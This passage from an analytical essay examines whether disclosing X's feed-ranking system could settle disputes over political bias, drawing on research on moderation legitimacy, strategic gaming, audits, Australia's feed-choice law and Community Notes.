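Pan and colleagues tested procedural justice more directly. They showed each of 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions on posts chosen because people disagreed over them. They presented each decision as the work of paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The researchers had actually chosen at random whether each post stayed up or came down, so any process could be paired with either outcome.

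Participants rated the legitimacy of each process by answering five questions, and their total scores could vary by 20 points. The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. But participants rated a process about 7.4 points higher when they strongly agreed with its decision than when they strongly disagreed, which is four times the difference between the experts and the algorithm.

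If a fair process makes unwelcome decisions easier to accept, the choice of process should matter most to people who dislike the outcome. Pan and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of this, though their study had 93 participants and could have missed a moderate effect.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked this kind of question of 3,000 Americans, a sample matched to the national population. Participants imagined disagreeing with a decision about whether content was harmfully misleading, then rated different decision-makers from 1 to 7. The table gives averages from the researchers' model. The juries have three members who decide without discussion, except in the second row.

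| Decision-maker | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| Nationally representative jury of 30, tested for news knowledge, with discussion | 4.21 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.61 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

An accurate description of X's feed would have to mention an algorithm and a company that sets its weights. If people feel about ranking as they do about these decisions, they would start with little goodwill toward either. Telling them that software has no opinions may not help much. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 51% of participants chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four processes, but only 30% chose it as the most trustworthy, and 34% chose it as the least trustworthy.

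Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, although they still preferred experts to a basic jury of ordinary people. Republicans rated the best juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the reverse. Martel and colleagues think Republicans object to who the experts are, not to expertise itself, because adding a test of news knowledge made Republicans, like Democrats, see juries as more legitimate. Ratings of the algorithm, the company's head and the coin flip differed little by party.

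Both studies used hypothetical decisions about individual posts. Participants had no posts of their own at stake, and nobody explained a ranking to them.

### Which parts of a fair process disclosure supplies

Respect is the part of fairness that disclosure can most easily provide. In Jhaver and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents first learned of their post's removal from the researchers' invitation. One said the removal itself was fine, but "it's not ok that I didn't get informed". A notice would have resolved that complaint even if it changed nothing else.

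A published rule gives people only partial evidence of neutrality. They can see that it treats both sides alike on paper, but they need to know about other people's cases to see whether the platform applies it evenly. Many of the Reddit users complained that posts like theirs had stayed up. *In AI We Trust?* (2019), a study of decisions made with the help of AI, found that telling people what the system had decided for others raised all four measures of trust, though only slightly. That information could also lower trust if it showed that similar people had been treated differently.

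To have a voice, people need an appeal or some other way to respond, which disclosure alone doesn't provide. More detail also doesn't necessarily make a process seem more transparent. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) tested forms for reporting other people's posts that had no list of rule categories, a simple list or a detailed list. Average transparency ratings were almost identical, at 5.29, 5.35 and 5.27 respectively. The simple list made people feel slightly more able to express themselves than no list did (5.37 against 5.23).

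A company can also state its motives, but a suspicious user is least likely to accept that part of its explanation. A quarter of Pan and colleagues' participants said that paid contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and 16% worried that the platform could build its biases into an algorithm. Only 2% said anything similar about experts or juries.

### People who already think the platform is against them

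None of these experiments sorted people by whether they already believed a platform was suppressing their side. So they don't answer the most important question for political disputes, which is whether explanations make ranking seem fairer to people who believe this. Some of the results are still relevant to that question.

Kizilcec's explanation seemed to help only the disappointed learners, so explanations can work on people who have a complaint. But being disappointed by one grade is different from holding a settled belief about the grader. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a more political experiment. Researchers told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both Democrats and Republicans became more likely to believe this, and ChatGPT became less persuasive. A company that explains its own feed to people who distrust it may well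 find them harder to persuade too.

Even a reasonable person could stay suspicious after reading a company's reassuring explanation. Suppose every fair company would publish one, and 90% of biased companies would too. Suppose also that an outside audit would clear every fair company and 20% of biased ones. The table shows how two people should revise their belief that a platform is biased after seeing either a reassuring explanation or an audit that clears the company.

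| Belief beforehand | After the explanation | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 17% |
| 90% | 89% | 64% |

The explanation should barely change either person's belief, because a biased company would probably give the same one. The audit should change both people's beliefs a lot, though the second person would still think bias more likely than not. If that person also distrusted the auditor and thought 80% of biased companies would pass, their belief in bias would fall only to 88%.

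Many Americans probably start with beliefs close to those in the table's second row, since in Pew's 2024 survey two-thirds of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought deliberate censorship very likely. They may change their minds even less than the table suggests, because committed partisans tend to see neutral material as hostile to their side.

### When reassurance and accuracy differ

An explanation can make a system seem fairer than it is. Researchers tested Facebook's "why am I seeing this?" button for advertisements by running their own campaigns, so they knew which audiences they had chosen. According to Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. An ordinary user who felt reassured by one would have had no way to discover this.

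Accurate information can also lower trust. One of Eslami and colleagues' participants stopped using Facebook after the study because she felt that the company had lied to her by leaving posts out without saying so. Likewise, a user whose "Under the Hood" report lists hidden posts may trust X less but understand it better.

Experiments that measure only trust can't show whether an explanation informs people or only reassures them. Suppose people with no information rate both a fair feed and a biased feed 4 out of 7 for fairness. A reassuring explanation raises both ratings to 5. An informative one raises the fair feed's rating to 5 and lowers the biased feed's to 2. On average, the reassuring explanation raises perceived fairness by 1 point and the informative one lowers it by half a point, so a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly recommend the reassuring one.

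A better experiment would use two simulated feeds, one of which secretly multiplied one party's scores by 0.8. Researchers would first ask participants how likely it is that platforms suppress their side. They would then randomly assign each person one of the feeds and either no explanation, a general one, or a detailed one that showed how the feed treated similar posts from the other party. If the detailed explanation worked, people who initially suspected the platform would rate the fair feed higher, and people who initially trusted it would rate the biased feed lower.

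## Whether complete disclosure could end the dispute

A company's explanation of its feed always leaves something out, and a suspicious user can assume that the missing part would reveal political bias. To leave nothing out, a platform such as X would have to publish everything in this table.

| What the platform publishes | What outsiders could do with it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Look for rules that depend on party or viewpoint | Spammers and hackers learn how the defences work |
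| Scoring weights | See how much a reply counts compared with a like | Authors write posts to suit the formula |
| Model parameters | Get the network's predictions for any post | Rivals can copy an expensive model, and the parameters contain information about users |
| Training data | Check whether the network learned from a lopsided group of people | Anyone can see what millions of people read, liked and reported |
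| Each user's inputs | Recalculate a real person's feed under different rules | The same loss of privacy, unless users get only their own |
| Log of changes and experiments | Match a drop in reach with a change in the rules | Rivals learn what the company is testing |

X has published its scoring weights, much of its code and a partial record of changes. The material it hasn't published would probably tell researchers more. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that training data matters much more than code, because the data contains the patterns that a recommender uses. Models trained on the same data by different methods will usually behave more alike than models trained on different data by the same method.

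Publishing the model's parameters would put users' privacy at risk, as publishing the data would. According to JOPR, X's network contains a learned representation of each user, in addition to the recent history it reads, so publishing all the parameters would reveal these representations too. Someone who knew the politics of a few thousand users could compare their representations with everybody else's and guess how millions of strangers vote. X could leave out the representations, but then nobody could reproduce the real feeds exactly.

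A log would settle some small questions. JOPR found a mechanism in the August 2026 code that can withhold a set percentage of posts from particular readers for an experiment, with the default set to zero. At 5%, a post would be missing from about one in twenty of the feeds it could otherwise have reached, and its author would notice only that views were down. The code also contains a complete alternative scoring method, which X has tested and switched off. Readers can see both features in the code, but they would need a log to know when X had used them and on whom.

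### Why someone would still have to measure the feed

People can't read and argue about a model's parameters as they can a hand-written rule, because the parameters are a very long list of numbers, none of them labelled as political. An engineer could trace every multiplication behind a post's low score and still be unable to give a reason for it, except that people with similar histories had tended to scroll past similar posts.

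Researchers would have to test the network much as they test a feed, by changing the inputs and comparing the outputs, though with far better control. They could give it volunteers' real histories and two versions of a post, identical except that one is about a Republican and the other about a Democrat. Suppose it predicts a 10% chance of a like for the Republican version and 8% for the Democratic one. The network may be biased, or it may have correctly predicted that these volunteers like Republicans more.

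Researchers could test the network's predictions for political bias by comparing them with what users did. Suppose they collect posts for which the network predicted a 4% chance of a reply, and find that users replied to 4% of the right-wing ones and 5% of the left-wing ones. The network would then be underestimating replies to left-wing posts, and at X's August weight of 5 for a reply, those posts' scores would be 0.05 points too low on average.

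Nobody could find this error by reading the code. Comparing the network's ratings with people's reactions could reveal it, but only for posts that people saw. If the network rates some left-wing posts so low that they never appear, there are no reactions to check, and the error could last for years. The platform would have to show some low-rated posts at random to discover it.

### What people do with published rules

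Another objection is that people who know the rules will exploit, or "game", them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If it starts admitting pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of unread books, and the number no longer predicts much. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

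Their model is a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule f, which labels each case +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). "Contestant" can change a case from x to y at a cost of c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a Contestant facing rejection will change something only if an acceptable change would subtract less than 2 from its payoff.

Ranking has more than two outcomes, but authors can weigh gains against losses in the same way. The invented left-wing post from earlier has a 12% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Counting only those two actions, it scores 0.5 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.16 at X's August weights. Suppose adding "Prove me wrong" would raise the chance of a reply to 4% but annoy some readers, lowering the chance of a like to 10%. The score would rise to 0.25, just above the right-wing post's 0.24.

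Suppose also that the author dislikes writing this way and will do it only for a gain of more than 0.05 points. If w is the reply weight, then

gain = 0.02w − 0.01

and the author games the formula whenever w is above 3. At a weight of 5 the gain is 0.09, which is worth it. At 2 it is 0.03, which isn't.

If the right-wing author makes the same change, with the same effect on likes and replies, that post rises to 0.33 and again ranks above the other. Readers then see two annoying posts instead of none, and replies become a weaker measure of what interests people. If only one side's authors are willing or organised enough to make the change, publishing the weight has created a political skew.

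This isn't fanciful. When X released code in January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) advised readers to leave hooks that make people want to reply, and to be "slightly contrarian". X hadn't even published the weights at that point. After it did so in August, a marketing firm brought out Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), whose advice is more wholesome. It tells authors to space their posts out and to write things that people will want to forward, on the grounds that you can beg for a like but not for someone to copy a link and send it to a friend. (The firm explains correctly that the formula uses predictions and then warns that one report outweighs a big pile of likes, which is the very misreading X had tried to correct.)

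Begging for likes fits the model well. A platform that expects gaming can give more weight to signals that are hard to fake, or set its rule with the gaming in mind. If a school wants families with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 to get a place, the school can ask for 150. Families with 60 books won't buy the 90 they would need, but families with 100, who already deserved a place, will have to buy 50 books they don't need.

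Hardt and colleagues prove that a near-optimal rule of this kind is practical to compute when costs have a fairly simple form, as with the books. For costs in general, the problem is computationally intractable. They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily reword a review, but removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of posting it. The method classified the reviews better than a standard method did, even with only a little gaming and a rough estimate of the spammers' costs.

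### Secrecy, delay and partial release

Platforms often say they keep their rules secret to stop people from gaming them. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from results. But they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance.

Hiding a rule can even lead the decision-maker to make more mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who know earlier rules but not the current one, like applicants who look up last year's admission scores. These people respond to an average of past rules, weighted toward recent ones. A number γ, between 0 and 1, describes how long their memory lasts. In the worst case, a decision-maker who hides the current rule can make on the order of 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as one who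 publishes it, or about ten times as many when γ is 0.9.

A mathematical result proves that hiding a rule can backfire. People who know the rule react to it predictably, so the decision-maker can allow for their reactions. People who are guessing may make changes that don't help them, which makes it harder to tell what they were like beforehand. But the result is about the hardest possible sequence of cases, so a platform fighting ordinary spammers might still do better with some secrecy.

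The result also complicates the popular compromise of publishing the rules after a delay. If X published its weights three months late, authors would be responding to old rules, much as in the model. But the delay would hinder researchers very little, because they always audit past feeds. Delay therefore seems better suited to spam filters than to scoring weights, because a spammer following September's rules may fail in December, whereas ordinary authors will try to guess the weights anyway.

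Platforms could also release part of the information. Shao and colleagues list several methods that other researchers have studied, including publishing several possible rules, only one of which is real, adding random noise, and telling people what change would have altered their result. With the last method, an author might learn that a post would have reached strangers if it had not included a link, while X kept the detector secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute points to a broader list of options by Priyanjana Bengani, Jonathan Stray and Luke Thorburn, which ranges from documentation for individual users to code, data and research.

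### Whether the published code is the code that runs

A company could publish one system and run another. Musk has promised that outside reviewers will check for this on X, but users would then have to trust the reviewers.

With complete disclosure, outsiders could recruit volunteers, recalculate each volunteer's feed from the published system and that person's inputs, and compare the result with what the volunteer saw. If X used a different system for 1% of feeds, the chance that 300 random feeds would all match is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a test with a few hundred volunteers would probably catch a deception on that scale. It would probably miss a boost that affected one feed in 10,000, because the chance of 300 matches would then be 97%.

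Some feeds would fail to match for innocent reasons. JOPR describes how X can reuse a stored set of scored posts when someone refreshes within three minutes, and can move posts after ranking so that advertisements don't appear next to unsuitable material. The checkers would need records of both.

Cryptographers have proposed a check that doesn't require publishing the model or the data. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built such a system, ZKAUDIT, in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*.

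The company first publishes a digital fingerprint of its training data and another of its model parameters. Changing either would change its fingerprint, so the company can't swap them unnoticed. It also publishes a proof that training on that data produced those parameters. An auditor can then send a program, such as one that scores 1,000 pairs of matched posts and reports the average gap between the parties. The company runs the program and publishes the result with a second proof, which anyone can check in about a hundredth of a second. Outsiders learn the result and the model's general design, but not its parameters or the data.

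Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of auditing a recommender at as little as $10, but their model was small and recommended films. Producing proofs is far slower than checking them. For an image classifier, proving a single training step on one picture took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision. X's network, adapted from a large language model, would require much more computation. Researchers are working on this, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs of training for large language models.

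Even if proofs were cheaper, a company could still cheat in several ways. ZKAUDIT doesn't detect manipulated data, so a company could delete half of one party's supporters from the training data before taking the fingerprint, and the proof would still be valid. The company could also prove things about the fingerprinted model while using another one to fill people's feeds. To prevent that, it would have to issue a receipt with each feed and prove, for a random sample of receipts, that the fingerprinted model had produced the corresponding feeds. X's filters, labels and later adjustments lie outside the network, so a proof that covered only the network might not reveal a boost for a favoured politician.

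### How a platform could behave differently for auditors

Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution only then. A dishonest platform could cheat an audit in a similar way. Platforms already look for test accounts so they can remove them. A dishonest one could leave those accounts open and show them a more balanced feed than everyone else gets. It could also turn off a ranking boost during the weeks of a scheduled inspection.

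An audit that uses only test accounts would miss a company ranking posts differently for those accounts. Auditors could compare the test accounts' feeds with feeds donated by real users who follow the same people, and they could choose their dates in secret. A company would also need several engineers to build the deception and keep quiet about it, and any of them could tell a newspaper. But a mismatch wouldn't prove that the company had cheated, because some differences during an audit have legitimate causes. Meta, for example, took temporary measures against misinformation during the 2020 election study.

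### Agreeing on every fact

Suppose X passes every check. Its code has no rule about political parties, its network predicts reactions to both sides equally well, and everyone accepts that the published system is the one it uses. Researchers recalculate millions of feeds and find that right-wing posts get 55% of political exposure with a reply weight of 5, and would get 48% with a weight of 2.

A left-wing user says that X should use 2. A right-wing user replies that people answer right-wing posts more often, so those posts deserve the exposure. X says that 5 keeps people coming back. All three agree about what the system does and what changing it would do, but they disagree about the baseline. More documents from X couldn't settle that disagreement, because no baseline seems neutral to everyone.

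Complete disclosure would improve the argument by removing the need to speculate about secret blacklists. People could bargain over how much weight the ranking gives to replies, as they do over a tax rate. The losing side could still call the result biased, and it would be right when the result is compared with the baseline that side considers neutral.

### What disclosure could achieve anyway

These objections mean that disclosure can't end the dispute, but it can still settle accusations about plain facts. If X published its whole system and outsiders confirmed that X was running it, that would prove or disprove a claim that X multiplies Republicans' scores by 0.8.

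Even partial disclosure lets outsiders correct the company's staff. Nikita Bier of X said that predicted replies now count 15 times as much for friends' posts, but JOPR reads the August code as adding 15 to the usual weight of 5, for a total of 20, or four times as much. The bonus applies only to original posts by people who follow each other.

Disclosure should also deter crude interference. If X had kept a public log in 2023, the engineers who reportedly boosted Musk's posts would have had to record the change, or leave it out and risk a colleague exposing them. A log would do less to deter subtler interference, such as raising the weight of a behaviour that the owner knows is more common on one political side.

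Outside auditors may gain the most from complete disclosure. An auditor who found a skew could recalculate volunteers' feeds without the extra weight on replies, then without posts from strangers, and see how much of the skew disappeared each time.

### Confidential audits, notices and appeals

Most of those gains are possible without full public disclosure. An auditor could inspect the parameters, data and logs under a duty of secrecy and publish only the findings, which would avoid most of the privacy loss and gaming of the ranking. The EU's rules on data access for approved researchers are a step toward this.

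Waiwitlikhit and colleagues are sceptical of relying on trusted outside auditors. An auditor needs access to trade secrets, rare expertise and strong security, and often no candidate has the trust of both the company and its users. In a political dispute, users on each side may also distrust an auditor the other side chooses. Each side could nominate its own auditor, with both getting the same access and publishing whatever they agree on. Findings that both a conservative and a liberal auditor endorse should be harder to dismiss.

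In a survey by Martel and colleagues, Americans considered politically balanced juries more legitimate than an algorithm but less legitimate than subject experts. This suggests that auditors would need expertise as well as political balance to be seen as legitimate, though the survey didn't cover audits of ranking.

Notice and appeal help people whose posts a platform has restricted, and the Reddit survey suggests that explanations may make removals seem fairer. But when a post simply ranks low, there is no decision to appeal.

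A platform could instead give authors a breakdown. The author whose immigration posts fell from 10,000 views to 2,000 might learn that no label applied, that X had considered the posts for as many strangers as before, and that predicted blocks had doubled. Totals like these reveal little about any individual reader. They would be useful to spammers, so X might limit them to established accounts, as it did in the pilot of its label reports. Some authors would be relieved, and others would want to know why the network predicted more blocks.

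### A choice of feed

Users who distrust a ranking algorithm could turn it off. Australia's parliament voted on 25 November 2026 for a law that includes such a plan. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026) describes how platforms would ask new and existing users to choose a default feed, with either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, the minimum age for social media accounts in Australia.

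Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return users to recommendations on the next visit. Under Australia's plan, the user's choice would stay in place between visits (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026). The vote only gave the communications minister power to write the detailed rules, including which services must offer the choice. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law. A company that breaches its main safety duty could face a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition argued that the penalties could push platforms to restrict lawful speech.

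*Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless users asked for them. Defaults matter because many people never change a setting. For some years the EU has required large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but regulators there have complained that platforms make it too hard to opt out, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Австралія запровадила нові правила вибору користувачів для алгоритмів соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026).

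The Australian government's description of its planned new option covers only whose posts appear. GeekRadar notes that it leaves open how a platform orders them, although some coverage described the option as chronological. If a user follows 300 accounts and reads 35 posts a day, the order determines most of what they see, so a platform could still introduce political bias by ranking one party's posts last. Demotions could also continue, as they do in X's Following tab.

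Letting users choose their feed helps readers more than authors. Suppose an author gets 10,000 views per post, 6,000 of them from strangers, and 30% of those strangers switch to a feed that shows only accounts they follow. The author loses 1,800 views even though no one suppressed the posts. New and little-known politicians would lose most, since they depend more on strangers than famous politicians, who already have followers.

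Companies also have a commercial reason to discourage switching. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and others have repeatedly said people claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but use the app less when they have one. Even if that is true, it may not count against offering the choice, because people can be glad to spend less time on an app.

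It isn't clear that giving users a choice of feed makes a platform seem fairer. In the experiment with an invented video platform, the effect of control depended on explanations and users' prior knowledge. X has offered a chronological tab for years, and both political sides still accuse it of bias. Turning off the algorithm in their own feed doesn't reassure users who worry about what it shows other voters.

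Australia may produce better evidence. Researchers could survey users before and after platforms ask them to choose, and compare their answers with those from a country without the rule. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists research access to data and "sock puppet identities" among the bill's subjects, so the law may also affect how researchers can audit the new feeds.

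### Ranking by agreement across party lines

A platform could also change what it rewards. X's Community Notes already reward agreement between people who usually disagree. The software behind them doesn't ask anyone's party. It infers viewpoints from patterns in how people rate notes, using a formula that in simplified form is

rating = base + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

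The last term accounts for the approval a note gets because it suits the rater's side. X then judges the note by the remaining approval, which represents its helpfulness.

Suppose nine in ten raters lean right, 90% of right-leaning raters and 10% of left-leaning raters like Note A, and 80% of both groups like Note B. Note A wins on simple approval, 82% to 80%. If the base is 0.2, every rater has average generosity (0), and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right, then Note A has a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.4. This gives it ratings of 0.1 from the left (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4) and 0.9 from the right (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4). Note B has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0. With a helpfulness cut-off of 0.4, only Note B appears, even though left-leaning raters are a small minority.

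Some evidence suggests that people trust community notes. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. People on both sides of politics found the notes more trustworthy than plain warnings that a post was misleading. But the researchers attribute this mainly to the explanation in each note, not to greater trust in volunteers than in experts.

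The newsletter Indicator reported early in 2026 that AI wrote a growing share of the new notes that raters found helpful, routinely more than 20% in January, and that the share might pass half by the end of the year. Algorithms rank low in surveys of legitimacy, so the system could lose some goodwill even if the notes are better.

A platform could rank whole feeds by giving more weight to a like from someone who usually disagrees with the author. Angry partisan posts would lose much of their advantage, and a post saying "Prove me wrong" would no longer gain reach if it drew only hostile replies. Organised groups might respond by rating posts as their opponents would for a few months, so that the system misclassifies their viewpoint, and then approving their own side's posts.

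Equal approval from both sides also doesn't produce equal outcomes. Community Notes flag more posts by Republicans than by Democrats, and a feed ranked by the same principle might favour one party too. It would certainly favour uncontroversial posts. A well-sourced post showing that a popular senator took bribes might get little approval from the senator's side, and campaigners for an unpopular cause would do badly while it stayed unpopular, even if it eventually won.
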